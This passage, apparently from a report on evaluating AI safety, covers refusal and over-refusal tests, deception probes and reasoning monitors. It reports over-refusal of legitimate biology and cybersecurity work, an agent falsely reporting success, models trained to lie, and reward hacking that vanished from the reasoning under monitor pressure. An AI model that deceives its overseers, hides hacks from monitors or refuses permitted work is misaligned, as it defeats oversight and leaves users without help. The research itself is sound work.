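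AgentHarm scores did predict the results of one other test, in which Wang and colleagues gave the models 50 forbidden prompts inside three published jailbreak templates. After they adjusted for general knowledge, the rank correlation between safety on the two tests was +0.72 across 19 models (95% interval +0.17 to +0.97, reflecting the small number of developers). Some agreement is unsurprising because both tests measure whether a model goes along with harmful requests. For a different kind of misconduct, blackmail or leaking in fictional scenarios, the correlation with AgentHarm safety was only +0.13. These results support using one test of harmful compliance to predict another, but not to predict safety in general.

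### When refusing is the mistake

A model that refuses every request gets a perfect refusal rate but is useless, so *over-refusal*, the refusal of harmless requests, needs its own test set. Half of the prompts in XSTest are harmless but resemble dangerous ones, such as a question about killing a computer process. Wang and colleagues found that Claude 3 Haiku refused 60% of these and o3-mini refused 30%, while no other model refused more than 15%. Every model refused between 83% and 100% of the harmful prompts, so testing only on those would have missed most of the difference between the models.

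AgentHarm safety scores had almost no correlation with over-refusal across 17 models (−0.01), which suggests that high scores don't simply reflect a tendency to refuse everything.

Over-refusal rates also depend heavily on what people ask. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in 2026, it added safeguards that pass queries on some topics, such as cybersecurity, to an older model. It said they sometimes caught harmless requests but triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article published by DeepLearning.AI, reports much higher rates in independent tests. Vals AI, which evaluates models on economically useful tasks, reported that nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions led to refusals. Fable 5 also refused about 35% of the tasks in Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks.

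These figures are compatible because the 5% is an average over everyone's sessions, and most people presumably don't ask about biology or computer security. A drug company, whose employees often ask about biology, would learn more from the independent tests. The figures also depend on how an evaluator treats an answer from the substitute model. Vals AI published one set of scores in which it accepted such answers and another in which it counted every refusal as a failure.

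Testing the model without its safeguards also gives a different result. In the system card (the safety report published with a model) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, Anthropic reported very low over-refusal on prompts about its usage policy, users' wellbeing and bias. Even when a model rarely refuses harmless requests, the safeguards in a product that uses it can often block them.

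Developers sometimes choose safeguards that they know will block some harmless work. Anthropic did this for Fable 5.1, a later version with stronger cyber capabilities, by setting a wider safety margin for its classifiers. OpenAI likewise expected Astra's safeguards to slow or stop some legitimate work at launch, including defensive cybersecurity. Blocking a request can do harm if it delays the repair of a vulnerable system, but in a refusal rate it counts as a success or, at worst, an inconvenience.

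### What refusal measures are good for

Refusal measures are most useful for detecting change. If a model passed 93% of a fixed set of prompts last month and passes 70% today, something has gone wrong, even if nobody can say exactly what trait the test measures. Saturated tests can still detect such a drop. The tests also require so few resources that developers can repeat them after every round of training.

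In *RAS*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to make the check require even less work. People produce many modified versions of open-weight models, which anyone can download, and further training can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards. Their method measures activations instead of collecting and judging replies. It calculates a refusal direction from the original model, then checks how closely a modified version's activations on harmful prompts align with that direction. They use a small set of versions with known attack success rates to calibrate the result to a scale from 0 to 100.

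Across 18 other versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen models, the score correlated at 0.934 with the share of harmful requests that failed. It ranked 83% of version pairs correctly. For five Gemma versions, the method took under 7 minutes, excluding the work of measuring the calibration models, compared with almost 9 hours for collecting and judging replies.

The score can also be wrong about a particular model. During calibration, one Gemma variant was less aligned with the refusal direction than the official model, but complied with fewer harmful requests (8% versus 23%). Huang and colleagues therefore recommend using the score to decide which versions to test more thoroughly, not to replace testing.

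Comparing successive models on the same prompts can also favor the newer model. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI expects older models to refuse less often in its fixed jailbreak tests, because automated attackers wrote the prompts to break earlier GPT models. If the cyber tests behind the 59% and 91.5% figures were built the same way, part of the improvement reflects the choice of prompts. OpenAI took half the prompts in the fixed tests from an attacker it had not used to generate training data, so Astra's results there don't depend only on familiar attacks.

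### Grading the answer instead of the refusal

OpenAI has moved much of its testing away from refusals. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) explain why with two prompts about igniting a pyrotechnic material from a distance. Both ask for the same details, but one reads like an engineering exercise and the other asks how to do it. OpenAI's o3, trained to judge whether a request was acceptable, answered the first in full and refused the second.

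They proposed training the model on the safety of its answer instead. Graders give each answer a safety score s and a helpfulness score h, both from 0 to 1, and the reward is their product:

r = h × s.

Suppose, using invented scores, that complete instructions for building a weapon get h = 1 for helpfulness and s = 0 for safety, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal is perfectly safe but barely helpful, so it gets s = 1 and h = 0.1, for a reward of 0.1. A refusal that explains the danger and suggests a safe alternative might get 0.6, so the model would receive a higher reward for doing more than refusing.

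Multiplying the scores also lets greater helpfulness make up for a small loss of safety. An answer that breaks the policy slightly, with s = 0.8 and h = 0.9, scores 0.72 and beats the safe alternative. How much this matters depends on how harshly the graders score small violations.

Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. They trained two versions of a model that differed only in the kind of safety training. The version trained on answers was safer on *dual-use* prompts, where the user's purpose is unclear, slightly less safe on openly malicious ones, and about as safe on the rest. GPT-5 Thinking, which was also trained with the new method, was 9 percentage points safer than o3 on dual-use prompts and 10 points safer on malicious ones, though the two models differ in many other ways.

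Unsafe answers also became less harmful. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, a grader rated 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. A refusal rate would not show this change, because it counts every unsafe answer as a failure to refuse, however harmful the answer is.

The gains in helpfulness are harder to interpret. The scale gave a bare refusal the lowest possible score, so part of the improvement on malicious prompts came from the scoring method. Human reviewers provide a better check. On 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy rated 90% of GPT-5 Thinking's answers safe, compared with 85% of o3's. They found GPT-5 Thinking's answer more helpful in 56% of comparisons and o3's in 32%.

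Other researchers want to improve refusals without changing which requests a model declines. *ALTSTEER* (2026) aims to do this by steering the reply towards an explanation and constructive alternatives.

OpenAI's system cards reflect the change. For GPT-5, OpenAI had language models check whether each answer was "not_unsafe", meaning it did not break the relevant policy. By GPT-5.6, OpenAI had replaced its older standard tests, which most models now passed, with difficult conversations modelled on real use. The main measure in the Astra system card is the "safe completion rate", which covers a model's actions as well as its replies. OpenAI also plots safety on harmful requests against helpfulness on legitimate ones, so that a model can't look good by refusing everything. It still reports refusals for the fixed jailbreak tests.

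Output grading comes closer to the decision question than counting refusals does, but it measures whether an output breaks the developer's policy, not whether the output helps someone do harm. In the pyrotechnics example, GPT-5 withheld the numbers but offered a circuit template that the user could fill in with a manufacturer's figures. That could be useful to a licensed professional. Whether it would also help someone build a bomb depends on who is asking and what they could easily find elsewhere, and the grader has no information about either.

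The amount of harm also depends on who uses the model. Yu and colleagues graded replies to simulated American teenagers in several kinds of mental-health crisis. In scenarios about suicide attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each fell below the required standard in 12.5% of cases. But the estimated potential harm was about 14 times as high for GPT-5.6 Sol, because far more teenagers use ChatGPT than Claude. Yu and colleagues present this estimate as an illustration based on assumptions about usage. Counting the people harmed would require finding out what happened to users after their conversations.

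## Does a deception probe detect an intent to deceive?

A grader that reads a model's answer can judge whether the answer is safe, but not whether the model is trying to mislead anyone. Suppose the drug company's agent exports patient records and then tells the data manager, "No records have left the system." Better logging may fix this if the agent made an honest mistake, but if it is covering up the export, the company may have to stop using the model. Some researchers hope to tell these cases apart with deception probes, which read the model's activations instead of its words.

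The wording of a text may reveal little about whether its writer believes it. Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025), in *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, had people argue for claims in writing and asked them whether they believed those claims. Text classifiers that did well on older deception datasets performed near chance on these arguments. This suggests that the classifiers had learned quirks of the older datasets, though the result may not carry over to language models because the writers were human.

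### How a linear probe works

Researchers build a probe in four steps:

1. They collect replies and label each one honest or deceptive.
2. They run the replies through the model and record the activations at one layer, or stage of its computation. Each token (a word or part of a word) has its own list of activations, often thousands of numbers long.
3. They fit a direction, a set of weights that gives the deceptive examples high scores and the honest ones low scores.
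4. They average the scores over each reply and choose a threshold, often one that flags 1% of ordinary chat replies.

The usual fitting method is logistic regression, in which the score for a list of activations h is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·h + b))).

Here w·h is the weighted sum of the activations, and b shifts every score up or down. Suppose there were only two activations, with weights of 3 and −2, and b were −1. Activations of 1.0 and 0.4 would give 3.0 − 0.8 − 1 = 1.2, for a score of 0.77. Activations of 0.3 and 0.6 would give −1.3, for a score of 0.21.

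Logistic regression finds the direction that best separates the deceptive examples from the honest ones. If the two groups also differ in tone or topic, the probe may learn that difference instead.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research published the best-known early result in 2025, using the open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes the training method. Each statement of fact was inserted as if the model had written it, once after a prompt telling the model to pretend to be an honest person and once after a prompt telling it to pretend to be a deceptive one. The researchers dropped the last five tokens of each statement, so the probe was trained only on the beginning, such as "The blue whale is the". The label therefore recorded which instruction the model had received, not whether it said anything false.

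The probe nevertheless did well on quite different tests, including one in which a simulated trading agent hid its insider trading and one in which a model deliberately underperformed on a safety evaluation. Its AUROC, also called AUC, ranged from 0.96 to 0.999. Here, AUROC is the probability that a deceptive reply scores higher than an honest one, so a value below 0.5 means the probe tends to score honest replies higher.

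The published recall was less reliable. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, could reproduce it only by copying an apparent error in the released code. The probe scored each reply by averaging its token scores, but the code set the threshold using individual token scores. Correcting this lowered recall on a role-playing test from 96% to 73.2% at a nominal 1% false-alarm rate. The error does not affect the AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold.

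### Five things a high score could reflect

Suppose a probe gives a high score to the agent's statement that no records have left the system. At least five situations could produce that score.

| What the score may reflect | What happened in the example |
|---|---|
| A false statement | The records left, but the agent saw no sign of it. |
| A statement the model believes false | The agent saw the export succeed and said the opposite. |
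| An instruction to act deceptively | The prompt told the agent to play a dishonest employee. |
| A learned reflex | Training rewarded the agent for reporting "no incidents", whatever had happened. |
| An attempt to create a false belief | The agent expected the manager to believe it and cancel an audit. |

These can overlap. For example, an agent that follows an instruction to deceive may also say something it believes is false. But each of the first four can occur without an attempt to deceive, so a probe that detects one of them has not necessarily detected intent.

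Researchers commonly define a *lie* as a statement that the speaker believes is false. *Strategic deception* is an attempt to make someone believe something false to bring about some outcome. An actor on stage says things she knows are false without trying to fool anyone. An agent can also deceive without lying. If it tells a manager "the access log shows no errors", the statement may be true and still lead her to think that nothing was exported.

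Detector names often blur the distinction between lying and deception. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), which evaluates eight earlier probes, notes that some developers present a probe as a deception detector when it was effectively trained to detect lies.

*Position* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026) tested two of the Goldowsky-Dill probes on replies that looked deceptive but fooled nobody. In some, the user had asked for sarcasm or for wrong answers only. In others, the model spoke as a medieval peasant, rehearsed a deceptive line from a play, or translated one. The probes often flagged these replies. Flagging a deliberately wrong answer in a game is a mistake for a deception detector, but it could be correct for a detector of statements the model believes false.

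### Why it is hard to label an example as deception

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that nobody yet has the labelled examples needed to test a detector of strategic deception. To label a reply correctly, a researcher has to know what the model believed and what it was trying to achieve, and the paper gives several reasons why the transcript may not show this.

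Smith and colleagues want detectors to find strategic deception, such as a poker player's bluff. She bluffs because she expects her opponent to believe her and fold, and she would stop if she learned that he had seen her cards. Other deception involves no strategy. A stick insect fools predators with its body and can't stop doing so. An opossum plays dead only when threatened, but by instinct. A dog may whine at the door as if it needed the toilet because whining has previously got it into the garden.

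To tell a deliberate bluff, like a poker player's, from a reflex, like an opossum playing dead, a researcher has to change what the target model believes and see whether its behaviour changes. A single transcript can't show this. Smith and colleagues give the example of a model trained to summarise loan applications. Training rewarded it for favouring some nationalities, and a monitor penalised it for mentioning nationality. The model learned to describe disfavoured applicants in harsher language. It might have planned to hide its bias from the monitor, or it might just have acquired a habit of describing those applicants harshly.

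Role-play can also make it unclear whether a model intends to deceive. MASK, a benchmark of model honesty, includes a scenario in which a Secret Service agent hides a security breach from the President. When Gemini 2.5 Pro played the agent, it described itself snapping to attention and wrote the scene as if for a novel. MASK's rules label the reply dishonest because it contradicts a fact in the prompt. But if the model was writing fiction, it may not have been trying to deceive anyone, even though its character was deceiving the President. When asked directly, the newer Google models judged most MASK prompts implausible as real instructions.

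The same doubt applies to the insider-trading test that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used, because the prompt gives the model an elaborate role as a trading bot. In another test, a user asked for a single-letter answer to a biology question and said that the correct answer would help build a bioweapon. Gemma 3 27B gave a wrong letter, then often said it had done so to disrupt the plan. Labeling every wrong answer as deception would include even the responses in which the model told the user what it had done.

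A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model made by another company, and found it very hard to make Gemini drop the claim. By contrast, a request to stop role-playing almost always made it drop a MASK character. If the prompt changed Gemini's belief about its identity, "I am Qwen" was an honest mistake, but a researcher who assumed Gemini still believed it was Gemini would label the statement a lie.

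When the labels are doubtful, high and low scores are equally weak evidence of whether a probe works, so this argument doesn't show that probes fail.

### Five ways around the problem

Smith and colleagues consider five workarounds and think all are useful but none is sufficient. The simplest is to ignore intent and look for statements the model believes are false. Such statements are easier to produce and label, and many deceptive plans require them. But the researcher still has to establish what the model believed in that context, and role-play and belief-changing prompts cause the same problems as before. Such a detector can also miss deception that uses only true statements.

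Another approach labels replies using the model's written reasoning. If the model writes that it plans to fool the user, the label is fairly reliable. But if it deceives without writing down the plan, the researcher will label the reply honest. A detector that only recognised written plans would then score perfectly against these labels.

Researchers can also train a model to hold a particular belief and lie about it. But training directly shapes what a model says, so it may teach the model to make the false statement without giving it the belief. Researchers then have to check whether the model holds the belief, which was the original problem.

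Agents carrying out tasks provide better evidence because their actions can contradict their words. If an agent deletes a file and then says it never touched the file, the record of its actions contradicts its claim. But in real tasks, a false statement can have many other explanations, such as confusion or a habit learned in training, and today's models may rarely deceive strategically in ordinary use.

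The last option is to train the detector on simple lies and hope that it also works on strategic deception. Smith and colleagues accept that it might, but they object that nobody can test this without confirmed examples of strategic deception, and that a developer would want evidence that the detector works before taking a costly step such as withdrawing a model.

### Do instruction pairs capture intent?

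Natarajan and colleagues make the most direct claim that probes detect intent. They trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the honest and deceptive instructions, the facts, the layer and the choice of tokens. The wording of the instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in AUC, while the facts explained 2.5%. They concluded that the probes capture deceptive intent rather than the content of particular statements.

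The result is good evidence that the probes don't depend on the subject of the training facts. It doesn't show whether they detect an intent to deceive or an instruction to deceive, because every deceptive training example included such an instruction. The probes also had little chance to learn from the content of the facts, since most of them never read the end of the fact.

The probe with Goldowsky-Dill's original instructions had an average AUC of 0.689 across ten test sets that mixed lies, role-play and pressure to mislead. Its AUC ranged from 0.374 on one part of MASK to 0.984 on a game in which the model had to convince the user of something false. The best single probe averaged 0.721. Choosing a different probe for each test set after seeing the results raised the average to 0.797, so a company that knows which kind of deception it fears may do better with a specialised probe.

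One example suggests that the better probes may be measuring something other than intent to deceive. The researchers asked the model to act as a Boeing spokesperson and protect the company's reputation. When it truthfully answered a question about the 737 MAX, the original probe flagged the reply, but a probe trained on instructions to tell overt lies did not. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the original probe may flag honest replies as deceptive when the role calls for a lie, and that the overt-lie probe may respond more to whether a statement is correct. If so, the second probe did better partly because it was tracking truth instead of intent.

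### Liars' Bench

Liars' Bench (Kretschmar et al., 2025) tests whether detectors work on several kinds of lie. It labels replies by comparing what a model says with what it appears to believe. According to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), the benchmark's simplest setting counts a reply as a lie if the researchers told the model to deceive and it gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise gets right. The label therefore combines a deceptive instruction with a statement the model probably believes is false.

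In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) tested probes on four harder settings. The table shows their results for logistic regression on Mistral Small 3.1, using activations from about two-thirds of the way through the model. For the last column, they asked the model whether its last response had been deceptive, then trained a new probe on half of each setting's own examples.

| What the benchmark counts as a lie | AUROC, general probe | Recall, general probe | AUROC, probe trained on this setting |
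|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing the user of something false about itself, as instructed | 0.84 | 99% | 1.00 |
| Denying knowledge of the user's gender, after training to use it and hide it | 0.56 | 10% | 1.00 |
| Choosing a wrong answer to a hazardous question when the user plans harm | 0.31 | 76% | 0.82 |
| Denying hazardous knowledge that it showed elsewhere | 0.13 | 0% | 0.95 |

The general probe worked well only when the model was explicitly instructed to persuade someone of a falsehood. Its 76% recall on hazardous multiple-choice questions is misleading, because an AUROC of 0.31 implies that it also flagged at least 59% of the honest answers. On denials of hazardous knowledge, it scored lies below honest answers 87% of the time.

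The last column suggests that the activations contain useful information even where the general probe fails, but these probes could be relying on an incidental difference between the two groups. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) provides stronger evidence that the choice of training examples can make a probe miss a usable signal. Probes trained only on cases where the model complied had AUROCs near zero on deceptive answers at the final layer. Probes trained on both compliant and deceptive cases reached 1.000, even on a model that had learned from rewards to answer falsely every time. A likely reason is that when a model complies, the true answer is also the answer it is about to give, so a probe can learn either one.

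Some of the benchmark's labels are also doubtful. Cooney and colleagues had a model check the hazardous multiple-choice questions for Llama 3.3 70B, and the checker disagreed with the answer key in 34% of the cases labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled honest. The checker may have made mistakes too, but if the key is wrong, a model that chose the right answer could be labelled as lying.

### Models trained to lie

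Cooney and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute tried to create lies with better evidence for labelling them as lies. They trained 13 *model organisms*, which are models that researchers deliberately give a bad behaviour to study it. Some invented academic citations, some gave wrong answers to maths questions in English, and some secretly assumed that the user was male or female. Each model stated its hidden behaviour in its written reasoning and denied it in its reply.

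The researchers then looked for signs that the belief affected other tasks. One model, which believed that the user was a woman, used feminine word endings when it translated a first-person sentence into French. When asked directly, it responded that it had no information about the user's gender. The translation together with the denial is better evidence of a belief than the denial alone, though the belief could still be tied to particular contexts.

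A probe in the style of Goldowsky-Dill's had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 when prompts told models to lie, but only 0.52, barely above chance, on the models trained to lie. Its AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75. It could still rank many lies above honest replies, so part of the problem was a threshold that no longer fitted. The balanced accuracy of a new probe, which read the activations at the model's answer to "did you lie?", fell from 0.81 to 0.65.

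These tests concern statements the model believes are false, and they partly distinguish belief from reflex, but they don't test whether the model was trying to fool its questioner. Cooney and colleagues also found that, across 31 open-weight models, detectors did better on the more capable ones, but only when prompts had told the models to lie.

### FIBS

In October 2026, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI reported much better results in *Telling FIBS*. They looked for *knowing falsehoods*, meaning statements the model believes are false, rather than for intent. Their training set, FIBS, contains 163,016 transcripts in 28 groups. In each deceptive transcript, the model contradicts something already established there, such as a tool result, so labelling the transcript doesn't require special knowledge of the model.

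The researchers tested the probes on agents doing ordinary computer tasks. In some runs, they told the agent to carry out a hidden side task that the user had not requested. After every tool call, they inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and measured how much higher the probe's deception score was for "No" than for "Yes". A judge model marked the step where the side task began. The researchers counted that step and every later one as sabotage, even if a step did only legitimate work.

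The best probes had an AUROC of 98.7% on one set of tasks and 98.0% on the other, compared with 97.7% and 97.6% for the strongest monitors that read the agent's actions but not its reasoning. The gap was wider when false alarms were limited to 1%. At that rate, the best probe on Qwen3.5 397B caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the sabotage steps than a monitor based on another large model, Kimi K3. The researchers chose each threshold using the test data, so a threshold fixed in advance might give different error rates.

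A probe that only recognised the instruction to do a side task would have done worse here, because the steps before the sabotage began counted as negative examples even though the agent had already received the instruction. But the labels don't record why the agent acted. A model following orders and a model with its own plan could take the same step and give the same false answer about it.

FIBS also tests lies that no reader of the transcript could identify. In one test, two models denied having a hidden goal that only one of them had. With the written reasoning removed, a probe told the two apart with an AUROC of 99.5%. A monitor that reads only text could not do this, so the result is some of the best evidence that probes can use what a model believes.

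Hollinsworth and colleagues tested probes on eight models with hidden goals, including seven types from Cooney and colleagues' study. AUROCs were above 90% for five models, 81% and 83% for two, and 63% for the one that underperformed at maths. They used far more training data and more complex probes than the earlier study. They also discarded lies that a monitor of the written reasoning had not flagged, which left only the clearer cases. Comparing the probabilities that the model gave to admitting and denying the lie is a much simpler method and did about as well, with a median AUROC of 91.3% against 90.8% for the probe.

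The researchers argue that the maths model may not have believed it had a hidden goal. When they put an example of the hidden behaviour in the conversation, the probe's AUROC rose from 63% to 93%. Their explanation is plausible, but it also shows how hard the labels are to check, because either the probe or the label could be wrong when the probe's result doesn't match the label.

### AgentDecept

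Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDecept*, compare what an agent tells the user with the record of what it saw and did, rather than asking what it believes or intends. In one task, an agent had to forward the return label for a cabinet, but the file was unreadable. One agent told the user so. Another created its own label under the original filename, emailed it and reported success, which earned it a higher task score.

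The benchmark has 477 everyday tasks that pressure the agent with something such as an official-looking notice or a broken file. A judge model labels a report as *falsification* if it contradicts the record, *concealment* if it leaves out an important fact the agent knew, and *equivocation* if it uses evasive wording about a known problem. Deception rates ranged from 0% for Claude Opus 5 to 25% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The labels mainly identify false or misleading statements. The judge checks whether the agent had seen the relevant evidence before labeling a report as concealment or equivocation, but it doesn't assess motive.

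The falsification probe had an AUROC of 0.979, but it caught only 7 of 37 deceptive runs at a threshold that flagged 1% of harmless turns, and 21 at a threshold that flagged 2%. These false-alarm rates are per turn, and runs averaged 16 turns. If false alarms on different turns were independent, a 1% rate per turn would flag about 15% of honest 16-turn runs.

The probe also used activations from the wrong model for a test of intent. Gemini produced the test transcripts, but the researchers had no access to its activations, so they ran the text through GLM-4.7-Flash, an open-weight model, and probed that instead. Such a probe can detect signs of deception that a reader might notice, but not any belief or aim that Gemini did not reveal in the text.

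### What an alarm or a silent probe can justify

An alarm can justify further inquiry even if nobody knows which of the five things caused it. Cooney and colleagues call this the "weak hope" for lie detectors. A signal that merely correlates with lying can still help people find problems. If a probe flags the agent's claim that no records have left the system, the company can check the export log to see whether the claim was false. But to find out whether the agent was trying to deceive, the company would have to rerun the case with changes, for example by telling the agent that the manager has already seen the log.

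The decision to block an action, by contrast, depends mainly on whether the action will do harm, so the company doesn't have to prove intent. An agent that leaks records without planning to does as much damage as one that planned the leak. The false-alarm rate matters more than intent, because at the drug company's base rate, a probe that flagged 1% of harmless actions would, like the text filter, produce almost entirely false alarms. The company could still use a probe as good as those in the FIBS tests to choose which actions go to a slower check, or to block actions directly if the agent can easily try another way. Hollinsworth and colleagues recommend probes for any deployment of a potentially risky model because probes cost little to run.

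An alarm from a deception probe is not enough to show that the model intended to deceive. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues propose matching evidence to the action it supports. Observed behaviour can justify monitoring and investigation. Evidence that the behaviour reliably causes harm strengthens the case for restricting a model. To attribute the behaviour to an internal aim, researchers have to intervene, for example by changing the incentives or the suspected internal cause, and rule out simpler explanations.

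A probe that does not fire gives the weakest support for a broad claim, because the result's value depends on whether the probe would have fired in that situation had the model been deceptive. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained one model to steer paying business customers towards a fictional company, Bird Labs, and to deny doing so. With free users, it behaved like the original model. The probe caught 94% of the false denials to business customers, with a 2% false alarm rate. When the same model denied the same goal to free users, the probe flagged only 2% of the denials.

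Suppose a company thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has such a goal. If it questions the model as a business customer and the probe stays silent, the chance falls to

(0.10 × 0.06) / (0.10 × 0.06 + 0.90 × 0.98) = 0.7%.

If the company asks as a free user, the chance that the model has the goal stays at 10%, because the probe is equally likely to leave the denial unflagged whether or not the goal exists. The company would see the same unflagged denial in both cases, and it might not know which kind of user brings out the goal.

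Cooney and colleagues' "strong hope" is that a detector could support confident claims about a model's beliefs, for example that there is at least a 95% probability that a model does not believe it has a particular goal. They consider this far out of reach for the detectors they tested. The FIBS results are much better, but they don't cover models trained to evade the probe or models that deceive using only true statements. A model may also have a harmful goal without being aware of it. Its denial would then be sincere, and even a perfect lie detector would not flag it.

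## What do clean reasoning and good test behaviour show?

Most current models write out their reasoning, usually called the *chain of thought*, before they answer or act. The drug company can check this text as well as the agent's replies, tool calls and activations. Suppose the agent takes 10,000 steps in a trial before release, and its reasoning never mentions leaking records or hiding anything from a manager. That alone would not show that the agent did nothing wrong in the trial, or that it will do nothing wrong when employees start using it.

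### How a reasoning monitor works

A reasoning monitor is usually a second language model. The developer gives it the agent's task and reasoning, often with the actions as well, and describes the misconduct to look for. The monitor returns a score or a verdict.

Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), used this method to catch *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high score through a shortcut the task's designers did not intend. For example, a coding model might change the tests its program has to pass instead of fixing the program. They found that reading a model's reasoning can work far better than monitoring only its actions and outputs, even when the monitor is a weaker model. An edit to a test file can look like routine maintenance to a monitor that hasn't read, in the model's reasoning, that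 the real tests are too hard to pass.

The monitor is tested on whether it can tell if the text mentions misconduct, but the company needs to know whether misconduct took place. Coverage is the share of misconduct that the model mentions. At 89% coverage, even a monitor that reads the text perfectly will miss 11 of every 100 hacks.

A model can also mention misconduct without committing it. OpenAI published an example in which a user had told a model not to write code. The model considered writing it anyway and whether anyone could find out, then decided to obey. A monitor that flagged this reasoning as misconduct would be mistaking a mention for an act, though a developer might still want to know that the model had considered the risk of discovery.

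Models also need to write down less of their reasoning than they used to. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, tested models on maths problems without allowing any written working. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. This means that a moderately difficult plan no longer has to appear in Astra's written reasoning, though it doesn't show that Astra leaves misconduct out of it. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind these tests, that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than they expected.

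### Google's training accident

In October 2026 Google described what happened when a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the episode as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. The details come from a passage in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

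Google's researchers analysed a small training run that was not part of any released model. Hacking-related words in the reasoning became 61% less frequent over the run, but features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common in the solutions. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who tracked only the hacking-related words would have thought the training was working.

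The table puts these figures together. It starts from 100 hacks and assumes that hacks increased in line with the features in the solutions.

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| All hacks | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |

Under these assumptions, silent hacks roughly quadrupled, while hacks that a perfect monitor of the model's reasoning could catch fell by about 10%. The 61% figure is much larger because it measures vocabulary, and reasoning can reveal a shortcut in fewer words.

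A clean transcript also became weaker evidence of honest work. Suppose the 100 hacks came from 1,000 solutions, and every honest solution had clean reasoning. At the start, 11 of the 911 clean transcripts would have come from hacks, or 1.2%. By the end, 46 of 946 would have, or 4.9%.

Something else about the training might have caused the drop, so the researchers looked at a comparable run from after Google had stopped the graders from seeing the reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop, though it comes from one small run. The researchers could detect the silent hacks only because they had a second measure, based on the solutions, that the penalty did not affect.

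### Training against a measure

The result follows from how reinforcement learning works. The model produces many attempts, graders score them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. Suppose a hack earns 5 points more than honest work, and the graders take off 8 points if the reasoning mentions it:

- honest work: 0
- hack, mentioned: 5 − 8 = −3
- hack, not mentioned: 5

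The penalty makes honest work score better than an open hack, as intended. It also makes a silent hack score better than either, and raising the penalty from 8 to 80 would not change that. Some attempts happen not to mention the hack. These score higher, so training makes them more common, without the model having to plan it.

Economists call the general problem Goodhart's law, usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Mentions of hacking were a useful sign of hacking as long as nothing in training depended on them.

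When Baker and colleagues trained a model against a reasoning monitor, a little training improved its behaviour. With more, the model kept hacking but stopped revealing it in its reasoning. A developer who trains against a monitor may therefore see real gains at first and then be unable to tell whether they have lasted.

Many researchers conclude that developers should not base rewards on a model's reasoning. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research describes a method that follows this principle in the talk *Can you just train models not to scheme?*. During reinforcement learning, graders score only the model's actions, because grading its reasoning risks teaching it to trick the grader. Hobbhahn concedes that an earlier stage of training on written examples still puts some pressure on the reasoning.

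Leaving the reasoning out of the reward may not be enough to keep it accurate. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports experiments with a KL penalty, a common training term that discourages a model from drifting from its original outputs. The penalty was not designed to target descriptions of hacking, yet models trained with it learned to hack while their reasoning described an honest attempt. A plausible explanation is that the original model would have written honest-looking reasoning, so the penalty kept the reasoning close to that while the reward changed the solution.

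### When a model suspects a test

Developers train against behavioural tests too, at least indirectly. If a model fails a test, they usually change the training until it passes. The model may have learned to behave well in general, or only in situations that look like the test. The second possibility matters only if the model can distinguish tests from real use, and current models often can.

*Test awareness*, or evaluation awareness, is a model's recognition or suspicion that it is being tested. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend) in 96% of cases. The model may not have believed it was being tested in all of those cases.

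Suppose a model misbehaves in none of 1,000 test runs. If the runs represent deployment, the usual 95% upper bound on its rate of misbehaviour there is about 0.3%. But if the model suspected a test in 960 of the runs, and suspicion might change what it does, only the other 40 provide much evidence of how it acts when it suspects nothing. With no misbehaviour in 40 runs, the same bound is about 7%.

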